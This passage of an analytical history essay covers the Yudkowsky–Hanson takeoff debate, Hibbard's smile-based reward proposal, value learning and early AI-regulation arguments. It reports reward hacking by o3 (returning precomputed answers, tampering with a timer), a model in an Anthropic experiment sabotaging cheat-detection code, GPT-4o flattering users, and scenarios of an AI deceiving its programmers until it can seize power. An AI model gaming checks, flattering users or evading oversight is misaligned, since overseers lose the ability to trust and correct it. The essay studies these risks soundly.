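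Yudkowsky's most important concession, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, was that a takeoff lasting two years would support his core argument as well as one lasting a week. A two-gigahertz processor carries out about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁷ in two years, and he saw no reason why the number of steps needed for a takeoff should fall below one figure and not the other. But the difference matters a great deal to everyone outside the project because, as Hanson pointed out in the comments, people who noticed the AI after one year might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

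Hanson granted that explosive growth was possible and that historical trends were only suggestive. He said that a long series of powerful insights, each making an AI capable enough to find the next, would prove him wrong. Neither man changed his mind about the likely outcome. They debated again in June 2011, in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The question was whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists had controlled in their time.

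### If all the AIs advance together

Yudkowsky thought people would be in danger even if Hanson was right about sharing. AIs that could trade improvements could not install them in a human brain, which nobody designed to be upgraded. People would be "like a country that no one can invest in". An AI that thought thousands of times faster than a person would gain nothing by explaining its work to a person and waiting for a worse answer. He told Hanson it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep up with one another than that people would keep up with AIs.

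Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves. They would find it hard to agree to rob or kill all the humans without weakening the institutions that protected them from one another. People who owned land or shares could live well on a small part of a rapidly growing economy, even if nobody would pay for their labour.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, argued that one group could take over the world even in Hanson's own scenario. Simulated workers would have to rent the computers they ran on, and whenever someone produced a better worker, millions of copies of the old one would lose their jobs and be unable to pay. Shulman argued that Hanson's human investors would keep their wealth only if those copies accepted deletion peacefully. But if owners had that much control over their workers, one group could also use its workforce to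 seize power. Hanson answered that the power to repossess a worker's body for debt, as lenders repossess cars, was nowhere near enough to create a world dictatorship.

A shared takeoff would make it less likely that one company or one AI rules everyone else, but it would not by itself make people safe.

### A few deep insights or many small ones

By the end Hanson thought the dispute came down to how much of an AI's ability depends on its architecture, meaning its basic design, and how much on content, the many small pieces of knowledge it contains. Content accumulates slowly and developers can share it. A better architecture might come from one brilliant team. He calculated that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by

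2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

and considered even this nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He had read a good deal of AI research and saw mostly variations on a few old designs.

In a 2010 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky added to the book, Hanson compared a mind to New York. He wrote that the city's land was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city was organized, yet nobody expected a genius to discover a theory of cities, build a far better one and conquer the world with the profits. In his view, a city works well because people have got thousands of details right. Yudkowsky thought a mind was different, and expected a few deep principles to explain most of intelligence, as chemistry had explained what alchemists could only memorize.

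AI's history since then has partly supported each of them. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It is simple enough to describe in a few pages, and developers have used it for language, images, computer code and the structure of proteins. The transformer looks more like one of Yudkowsky's insights than like a city. He also predicted that any AI able to do biological research, say, would be able to learn many other jobs, and today's general-purpose models fit this prediction well.

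The transformer did not give Google control of the field, because anyone could read the paper describing it. Developers then made most of their progress by solving many engineering problems and by spending far more on chips and data, which a small team could not have afforded.

Developers also did not find the understanding of intelligence that Yudkowsky considered necessary. When someone asked whether he was using neural networks, he replied, "I think emphatically not." He mocked the plan of raising enough money for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the best available neural network on it. AI companies later did roughly that, and they still can't explain in detail how their models think.

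### Cyc and where knowledge comes from

Their clearest test case was Cyc, the project that Douglas Lenat started after Eurisko. By 2008 his staff had spent 23 years entering millions of common-sense facts into a computer, mostly by hand. Lenat believed that AI researchers spent too much time on clever designs and that someone eventually had to supply the knowledge. Hanson found this plausible. If Cyc ever knew enough to read, it could take in everything people had written, and the more it knew, the faster it would learn. Hanson called this possible but hardly inevitable, and did not expect it soon.

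Yudkowsky thought Cyc's facts were not knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count, but its statement that Paris is the capital of France would only relate one meaningless symbol to another. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the moon. Hanson objected that people would fail this test too, since nobody could hold a conversation if someone replaced all their words with random ones.

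Language models have largely settled the argument about Cyc in Yudkowsky's favour. Before training begins, developers replace each word or part of a word with an arbitrary number, much as in his test. The model then learns how people use the words from an enormous amount of text, and it answers questions about Paris far better than Cyc ever did. Hanson had written that getting human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy", but developers used roughly this method to build the models that now do much of the work of skilled programmers.

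Yet Hanson was right to insist that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", a need that Yudkowsky underestimated. Current models do so by learning from human writing. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does. He thought a few programmers could teach it at first, though he expected it to draw on a huge pool of electronic data later. An AI that learned as efficiently as he imagined would still be easier for a small group to build in secret, but nobody has built one.

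### How easily improvements move between AIs

Yudkowsky's strongest reason to expect a local takeoff was that AIs could not easily share what they learned. Two AIs with different designs would each form their own concept of an apple, and neither could read the other's. Programmers in 2008 could buy databases of chess games, but not chess knowledge they could plug into a new program. At AGI conferences he saw so many incompatible designs that he could hardly imagine any two exchanging knowledge directly. He thought an AI would find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI with different code.

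Hanson answered that academic "visionaries" always take incompatible approaches, while companies that want customers settle on common standards. New technologies usually appear in many forms, such as steam cars and pneumatic mail, before one form wins. Someone who starts from scratch rarely beats an established group whose members can build on one another's work.

This prediction has held up well. AI developers settled on similar designs, similar chips and much of the same training text. They also found a way to move abilities between models with different designs, by training one model on another's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). DeepSeek also trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's written reasoning, which made them much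 better at mathematics. Because all these models could learn from text, the transfer didn't require access to their internal concepts.

The main idea behind R1 also spread quickly. OpenAI had announced its first model of this kind only four months earlier and had hidden the model's full reasoning from users to make it harder to copy. Yudkowsky could reply that the method spread because people, not AIs, had found it, and because it was simple enough for another team to rediscover.

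### The gap between AI developers

In 2025 and 2026 no developer left the others far behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released models of broadly similar ability within months of one another, and the best Chinese models whose weights anyone can download are some months behind them. All of these developers depend on the same few makers of advanced chips and on large amounts of outside investment. Hanson's picture of leaks, common standards and firms that need one another describes this industry much better than the idea of a single AI in a basement overtaking the world.

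But released models are an incomplete guide, because the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. These companies use the unreleased models in their own research, which makes them more like UberTool than Engelbart was. They also do a much larger share of the relevant work than his team did, including most of the work on training methods. They differ from UberTool in that they have to sell access to strong models to pay for chips, which lets competitors study what those models can do.

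A lead of a few months may not stay harmless. Suppose one developer is always six months ahead. If AI's ability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is

2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4

times as capable as its rivals'. If ability doubled every three months, the slower rate that follows from Hanson's figures for the economy, the same lead would make it four times as capable. With a doubling time of 22 days it would be more than 300 times as capable. Hanson's own growth rates could therefore produce the dominance he thought unlikely, unless rivals also learned to copy much faster.

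To find out whether they do, an outside evaluator would need access to several companies' unreleased models at the same time, and would need to repeat the comparison every few months. If the leading project's lead, measured in months, grew as AI took over more of the research, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view, while a lead that shrank as progress sped up would support Hanson's. METR measured a much larger acceleration at Anthropic than OpenAI reported for itself, but they used different measures, so the results don't show that the gap between the two companies is widening.

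The evaluator should also record how long each important new method takes to reach other companies. Until now, much of this knowledge has spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. An AI that discovers a better training method won't take it to a competitor, so the leaks Hanson described could slow down just when a lead becomes most valuable. But a thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model has learned at once, and nobody could copy the knowledge of Engelbart's team that way.

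## Could an AI learn human values from examples?

Whoever controlled a self-improving AI would have to give it goals, and nobody could write down everything people care about. Hibbard wanted machines to learn these values by watching people. In a draft of his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of how a well-meaning designer could destroy the world. The two argued about it that June on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists and two transhumanist lists.

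### Smiles as a reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws like Asimov's could not make machines safe, because laws are always ambiguous. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". An intelligent machine would have to learn, and to learn it would need a measure of good and bad results. Hibbard wanted that measure to be human happiness.

Under his plan, engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. This is supervised learning, in which people label examples and the machine looks for a rule that reproduces the labels. The engineers would then hard-wire the rule into a more intelligent machine as its reward. That machine would learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever made people happy. It could also learn to predict happiness, so that it wouldn't sacrifice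 long-term happiness for short-term happiness.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximized average happiness might let unhappy people die, and one that valued human company might force itself on people who wanted to be alone. He thought machines should have no values that served their own interests.

Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Nobody teaches it that a molecular smiley face doesn't count, because it can't make one yet. Once it can, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs its makers' frowns. In a message of 6 June that Hibbard kept on his website, Yudkowsky explained that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people. He said most others who had made the same mistake had done so in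 conversation or by email, while Hibbard had published it in a journal.

### Two ways to sort 18 objects

Yudkowsky gave his clearest example on 12 June, in another message from Hibbard's collection. An AI learns what a smile is from 15 labelled items. Three are human smiles, and the other twelve are six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car. The AI then becomes superintelligent and meets 18 new items, which it could sort in either of these ways:

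| New items | Number | What its makers want | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 2 | Smile | Smile |
| Tiny smiley faces | 3 | Not a smile | Smile |
| Dogs, cats and boats | 8 | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | 5 | Not a smile | Not a smile |

Both sortings fit the training perfectly. So do many others, because if the AI may use any rule whatever, the 15 labels leave open all

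2¹⁸ = 262,144

ways of dividing the new items into smiles and other things. An AI can choose among them only through its inductive bias, the assumptions it brings to the data.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) extended the calculation to pictures in which each pixel is black or white. A two-pixel picture has four possible versions, which can be divided into smiles and non-smiles in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so it has 2 to the power of 65,536 possible versions, and the number of ways to divide them is 2 to the power of that number. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining ways, but any realistic number of examples still leaves far too many to count.

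However, the calculation doesn't show which rule a machine will choose. Children face the same enormous number of possible rules when they learn the word "dog", and they soon use the word much as their parents do. The calculation does show that a machine needs suitable biases, but a machine might have them.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard had objected on 5 June that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell the pictures from people, as any computer can, because the pixels differ. But he argued that the pixels don't determine whether a smiley face should count as a smile, because that depends on why someone is sorting the images. A person cataloguing paintings would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile, but would not want an AI to fill the galaxy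 with copies of her.

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky added a case where people were unsure. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage, whose family fought in court over whether to stop the treatment that kept her alive. An AI that had learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greece could not work out from them what to do about Schiavo. No ancient Greek was in her condition, and the people labelling the pictures would never have had to think about it. A superintelligence would create many more cases that nobody had considered. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning led to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, his plan for an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more.

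### The army's tank classifier

Yudkowsky's chapter illustrated the problem with a famous story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

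This probably never happened. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about the decade, the army, the kind of tank and what the network had really learned. It traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who was in the audience, raised the possibility that a network was telling bright pictures from dim ones. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who may have been the speakers, published work on finding tanks in aerial photographs in 1964 and reported no such failure. Their group had already studied ways to remove differences in brightness.

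The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told the story in a 1992 article, calling it a "legend" in the passage that *Detecting Tanks* quotes. Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold the story in a book the same year.

Yudkowsky's point holds without the story, because networks do make this kind of mistake. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

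Hibbard complained that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. Yudkowsky replied that a network the size of a planet, given the same photographs, would have failed in the same way. He also imagined an army that wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs, and was annoyed to get a tank detector. But a planet-sized network that had also seen millions of other pictures might well infer that the army cared about the tanks, so whether a network fails this way depends on what else it has learned.

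### Hibbard's defence of reinforcement learning

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky which failure he was predicting. Hibbard argued that if reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence, it can't produce a dangerous superintelligence either. If it can produce intelligence, a fair example must involve a machine that is intelligent in every respect, including its understanding of people. He thought the machine in Yudkowsky's example didn't meet that standard.

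Yudkowsky answered that he was predicting a failure of friendliness, although he also doubted that reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence. Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning was the problem of learning behaviour that brings more reward, not a particular algorithm, and that many algorithms might solve it. He counted evolution as one example, since survival reinforces useful mutations, and science as another, since successful experiments reinforce theories. Showing that one crude algorithm would fail therefore could not refute his proposal.

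He was right about that, but it doesn't help his proposal much. A better reinforcement learning algorithm gets more reward, so if the reward counts smiley faces, it will make more of them. The objection to a badly chosen reward therefore applies to every algorithm that solves the problem well, including those nobody has invented yet.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, took a position between Yudkowsky's and Hibbard's in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He thought that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea because the goal was too shallow, but he agreed with Hibbard that intelligence requires reliable abstract concepts. In his view, a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had mistaken them for happy people. Yudkowsky replied that this made Hibbard's plan worse, because a machine that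 could distinguish smiles from happiness but was rewarded for smiles would keep producing smiles.

### Learning from human agreement

By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of happiness. His 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* had proposed a design with two interacting layers. One layer would learn to recognize people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognized agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as the first layer defined it. The machine would keep learning what happiness looks like as people and the world changed.

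Hibbard's best answer to the example of the 18 objects was that people constantly rely on agreeing about what words mean, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. A machine rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn that too. Hibbard accepted that people disagree about some cases, but thought the machine would follow the consensus wherever one existed.

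Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs. He replaced the smiley faces in his example with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which the machine might count as agreement. This objection is stronger than it sounds because Hibbard's machine learns who counts as a person from the people it already recognizes. If it ever classifies ten billion speakers as people, they outvote the eight billion real ones, and from then on their agreement confirms the mistake. Continual learning helps as long as people can correct the machine before it acts on an error.

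Hibbard also listed conditions for a fair test of his ideas. One was that the machine should keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness. If three people score 8, 6 and −5 on a scale from −10 to 10, their average is 3. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 7. If the machine counts the dead person at −10, the average falls to about 1.3, so it has no reason to kill. But everyone who is born and later dies lowers the average for ever, so a machine that can't prevent death has a reason to prevent births.

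Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, thought that no list of conditions would be enough. On 7 June he objected that the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that nobody would recognize people in that state as satisfied with their lives. He argued that satisfied people have love, meaningful work and interesting conversations, and that the machine would know this as well as Powell did. He therefore saw no reason for it to do something that Powell could see people did not want.

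Powell wrote that he cared "about what people say they want," whereas Hibbard's machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard replied that the machine would take what people say into account, because it is an important part of how they express their emotions. That would be true if the engineers succeeded in making satisfaction, in this full sense, the machine's reward. Powell had asked how they would do that, and Hibbard answered mainly by describing what the machine would know.

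Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI built to produce human smiles would be dangerous even if it had a perfect definition of one. It could cut off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and copy them. A reader of his essay added that a weak AI with this goal would gain little from the few smiles it could get by pleasing its programmers, and would do better to trick them into trusting it until it could make smiles by itself.

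### Freeman's proposal to learn from behaviour

Tim Freeman, also on SL4, wanted an AI to learn what people want by observing everything they do. It would look for the simplest explanation of their behaviour in terms of their beliefs and goals, and then help them achieve those goals. In *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman (2007) answered two objections from the programmer Wei Dai.

Wei Dai's first objection concerned a person who asks the AI for an apple. What the person means depends on what they expect the AI to do, which depends on what the AI thinks they expect, and so on in a circle. Freeman answered that the process would stop because the AI would consider many explanations of the person's beliefs and give more weight to simple ones, which can't contain endless layers of guessing.

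He also had to explain how the AI would weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 if the AI cooks curry and 0 if it cooks pasta, while Ben's is 0 for curry and 6 for pasta. Curry has the higher total, 10 to 6. But doubling all of Ben's numbers would not change any choice he makes, and it would give pasta the higher total, 12 to 10. The AI can't work out from behaviour alone which numbers to use. Freeman proposed to keep everyone's utility between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1,023. That rules out very large numbers, but Ben's original and doubled numbers both fall within those limits. Freeman pointed out that people make such comparisons all the time, and would agree that one person's wish to stay alive outweighs another's wish for dinner, so some method must exist, though not necessarily his.

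In December Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, explained how the AI would treat harm. It would score an action as

compassion × (gains to people) − respect × (losses to people)

and Joshua Fox had asked why it needed two separate weights. Freeman answered that with equal weights the AI would behave like Robin Hood. It would take money, or even internal organs, from one person whenever somebody else needed them slightly more. If respect was far too high, it would do almost nothing, because nearly every action harms someone a little. He guessed that respect should be about ten times compassion. An action that gave people 100 units of benefit would then be acceptable if it cost others 8 units, but not if it cost them 12. To find the right ratio, he suggested showing the AI videos of violent crime and comparing what the victims lost with what the criminals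 gained.

In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, the blogger Peter (2007) wrote that Freeman's design came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power, but he disliked its adjustable weights. He objected that Freeman was tuning the design until it matched his own intuitions about familiar cases, such as whether the AI pays the grocer. A design tuned this way might go wrong in situations nobody had imagined. Peter also found no clear explanation of how the AI would get from behaviour to utility.

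Later researchers worked on that gap. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015) studied how to infer the preferences of people who have false beliefs and plan badly. If a man walks to a restaurant that closed last week, for example, an AI that assumes he knows it has closed will wrongly infer that he wanted to go to a closed restaurant. But people also care about many things they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that an AI can infer some of these values from ones it already knows, because human values have a rational structure. If a woman wants her daughter to be healthy, she presumably also wants the water at her daughter's school to be clean, even if she has never done anything about it.

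### What recent models have learned

Language models have confirmed much of what Hibbard and Legg said about concepts. If someone asks a current model whether a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces would be a good way to make people happy, it answers no and can explain why. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked two models millions of times to pick the odd one out of three objects. The models' choices implied groupings similar to those people use, such as animals and food. Economists have begun to use this knowledge. In *Revealing life preferences through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues explore whether models can reveal what people value when it is hard to measure with ordinary surveys.

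Yudkowsky had written that solving Friendly AI would require going beyond learning from labelled examples. He was too pessimistic about getting an AI to understand people. Developers trained large networks on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains far more about smiles and happiness than 15 labels do, so they did not have to solve the problem of the 18 objects in theory.

The evidence about rewards is much less favourable to Hibbard. AI companies train chat models in a way that resembles his two-layer design. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and praised their bad ideas. The company blamed this partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down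 ratings, which reinforced flattery because users approved of it.

Models trained to program by reinforcement learning sometimes cheat. In June 2025 METR described a test in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a faster program. Instead, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timer. o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could often see how the scoring worked, but in less than 1 percent of attempts at a broader set. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time.

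An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 suggests that a reward doesn't determine what a model learns from it. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways they had never rewarded. In 12 percent of trials, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The model learned different things from the same rewards depending on how it understood the situation, which is close to what Yudkowsky's two sortings were meant to show.

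### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

O3's ten answers show the difference between the two things that Hibbard and Powell were arguing about, knowing what people want and acting on it. The model knew what the user wanted but cheated anyway. Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, made this point in the title of a 2013 post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In the comments on *Magical Categories*, he added that people can't leave the problem to a superintelligence that understands them, because they have to choose the goals of the weaker AI that comes before it.

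Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, rejects all examples of this kind, including one in which an AI makes people happy by putting them on a dopamine drip. He considers such an AI logically incoherent and expects it to notice the fault in its design and make itself safer. But in o3's case, the conflict was between the scoring and the developers' intentions. o3 itself had no contradiction to repair, because its belief about what the user wanted was correct and its training had rewarded high scores.

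An obvious remedy is to use the model's own knowledge of people as its reward. This is the most promising form of Hibbard's idea, and companies already use language models to judge other models' answers. The difficulty is that a judge can be very accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor target. Suppose it gives a perfect score to one bad answer in 10,000. Someone who checks a hundred typical answers will probably never see the mistake. But a system that tries 100,000 different answers and keeps the one with the highest score will come across at least one such answer with probability

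1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

and may well choose it. The harder the system searches, the more accurate the judge has to be. Hibbard was right that machines would become good at recognizing what people want, but he did not allow for another machine searching for the judge's mistakes.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI tested how serious this problem is. They trained language models to score well with a learned judge, and used a larger model as a stand-in for people's real opinions. The larger model's scores rose at first, then fell as the judge's scores kept rising. The problem was less severe with larger judges.

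A test of Hibbard's 2004 design would use real people and much stronger models. One group of models would train against a fixed judge, as in his 2001 plan, and another against a judge that keeps learning from new human opinions. Independent reviewers would then examine the results at length, and their verdicts would never be used in training. If the reviewers found that the second group kept improving as its models became more capable, Hibbard would have been right that machines can go on learning values from human agreement. If their judge's scores kept rising while the reviewers' scores fell, Yudkowsky's objection would apply to both designs. The researchers would have to keep the models from knowing which results the reviewers would see. Even then, they could not safely test the case that worried Yudkowsky most, a machine powerful enough to ignore everyone's opinion.

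## Should self-improving AI be regulated, kept secret or opened to all?

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard told the SL4 and AGI mailing lists that politics would decide what values an AI learned, and that the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental error by neglecting this. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organizations, not on researchers' $5,000 desktops. Researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and many would want to benefit everyone. But wealthy organizations would hire them, buy their work or read it once it was public, and governments might seize it. A corporation would then build an AI that valued profit, and a government would build one that valued political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement, and an agency that monitored AI projects and enforced rules, could make these organizations protect everyone.

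He also complained that the Institute's guidelines left programmers to decide what words such as "good" and "mistaken" meant, so a company could define them to suit itself.

### Why the Institute opposed regulation

Hibbard was attacking a passage in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky had argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. Yudkowsky expected Congress or a committee to enforce whatever sounded plausible, probably unbreakable commands like Asimov's laws. He thought a review board could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but that it would also impose its ideas on all the more competent projects.

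He also doubted that anyone could check compliance. He compared a law requiring Friendly AI to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which consists of self-contained parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea, he argued, would write code that only looked modular.

Yudkowsky was equally opposed to a ban. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that "we" should give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that even if most countries banned AI, computers would keep improving until a hostile state, then a small faction, and finally a lone hacker could build an AI. The Institute's Brian Atkins raised a similar doubt on the Extropians list, asking in *Let's hear Eugene's ideas* whether the government would watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet typed.

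The Institute preferred what Yudkowsky called selective support, which meant choosing which technology should come first and helping to develop it. This didn't require a political majority, because each new supporter did some good. It also allowed for secrecy. If a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the Institute's expert on Friendliness. Unless society had become much calmer about the singularity, he didn't want the expert to tell anyone else, "including me", in case the news caused a panic.

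### The argument on SL4

Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered Hibbard within a day. He wrote that few people wanted to destroy the world and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could make those values fair to all of humanity, while anyone who didn't would not get the AI they had asked for, so people who fought over its values were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

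This doesn't answer Hibbard, because a company that can build a fair AI may still prefer a profitable one. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who truly understood the problem would use that understanding for something so "small and mean". That is a guess about people's characters, and Hibbard had warned against trusting individuals' good intentions. Hibbard replied on 11 May that an AI built for profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill many people. He added that government workers already regulated nuclear power stations, although nobody thought that was simple.

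Yudkowsky listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. One was that AIs would improve gradually, at about the same rate everywhere, with no "first" AI. Another was that officials could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard denied ruling out rapid self-improvement, but he expected a long period before it began.

By 29 May, Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that day that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that this made it dangerous. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

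### Prohibit, leave alone or regulate

In a message of 26 May, Hibbard considered banning AI, leaving it unregulated and regulating it. He thought a ban was technically impossible, because people would build outlaw AIs, and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits. He thought leaving AI unregulated would almost certainly produce unsafe AI. He called regulation the best of several bad choices, then answered list members' objections.

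| Objection | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| Officials are too stupid to understand the designs | Governments employ very able people, as the Manhattan Project did, and designers would have to convince them |
| Rules would slow down honest projects and let outlaws win | Outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could have enormous resources |
| Some countries would not regulate | Democracies are richer and might create a safe AI before others created an unsafe one |
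| Nobody can follow an AI's thoughts | Regulators can check its values, which determine what it will try to do |
| AIs could be no more intelligent than regulators can understand | Once safe AIs exist, they can design more intelligent ones and check one another's work |

Hibbard's weakest answer was about other countries, a problem he himself called disturbing. Shulman (2009) took up the problem six years later in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. He noted that opponents of regulation expected competition between countries to defeat it and often cited the failures of nuclear arms control. He also examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

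Hibbard did not want regulation yet because he thought that regulating early experiments would do more harm than good. He expected the public to demand action once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence. He thought this would leave enough time because he expected a soft takeoff, but he accepted that regulation would come too late if the change was too fast for governments to react.

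Each side's policy therefore depended largely on how fast it expected takeoff to be, as Goertzel had pointed out three days earlier. But a fast takeoff is a reason to regulate early rather than not at all. The Institute objected to early rules because, it said, nobody knew how to write good ones.

### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said every previous supporter had failed to do so. On 29 May Hibbard proposed that any machine that learns and can carry out at least N operations a second must have human happiness as its only initial reward. He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, which he hoped was high enough to exempt most ordinary software.

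To enforce the rule, he wanted to control chips, because chip factories are few and hard to hide. Manufacturers would build in a device that shut a chip down if someone used it in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. The public could buy chips that performed up to

10¹⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 10¹²

operations a second, and only inspected computing centres could have faster ones. In the strict version of the plan, only a government project could build powerful learning machines. In the looser version, private projects could get licences but would have inspectors in their design teams. Treaties and an international agency would extend the system abroad. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation and that a cheap new kind of computer could ruin the plan.

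The part about happiness supported Yudkowsky's case against regulation. He replied that if he were inclined to regulate, he would ban Hibbard's design, which he considered "invariably fatal". Hibbard's law allowed only one initial value, so it would have banned the Institute's design. Both men had thought hard about safe AI, yet each would have outlawed the other's work, so Congress could easily have chosen the wrong rule.

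Hibbard's idea of controlling computing power was better, because inspectors can count chips without understanding an AI's goals. But his numbers soon went out of date. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ AI training operations per second.

Yudkowsky had described another possible safeguard in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*. He wanted every self-improving program to count its own improvements. A program that normally made 1,000 a day should alert its programmers and stop improving itself when it reached 50,000 unreviewed improvements. He considered this an ordinary programming task, so an inspector could have checked for it. He also called it makeshift, because a more advanced AI might remove it.

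Twenty years after the challenge, Yudkowsky proposed controls similar to Hibbard's. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he asked governments to track every advanced AI chip they could, limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the limit as training methods improve. Lowering the limit addressed his own 2001 objection that progress would eventually put AI within reach of smaller groups. He now wanted nobody to build a powerful AI, so he no longer needed officials to recognize a Friendly design.

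### Opening the design to everyone

Before the 2006 Singularity Summit at Stanford, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how it would enforce its design without governments. The question was fair because Yudkowsky's plan depended on one careful project finishing first.

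In *Open Source AI*, presented at the AGI-08 workshop, Hibbard proposed publishing the design of a superhuman AI instead of keeping it secret. He argued that the people who design and pay for such an AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not. People who act for others are tempted to serve themselves, and the usual protection is to let everyone see what they are doing. Publication would also help people find mistakes. Even if the Institute could prove that an AI would stay friendly, mathematical proofs often contain errors, which other mathematicians find after publication.

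Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI's intentions would stay friendly. Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard answered that an AI's intentions are also part of the physical world, because they exist in its hardware.

In 1989 he had published the code of Vis5D, his program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions. He found its users generous, and the trouble he had feared never came. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, and few people would be tempted to misuse a program for displaying data.

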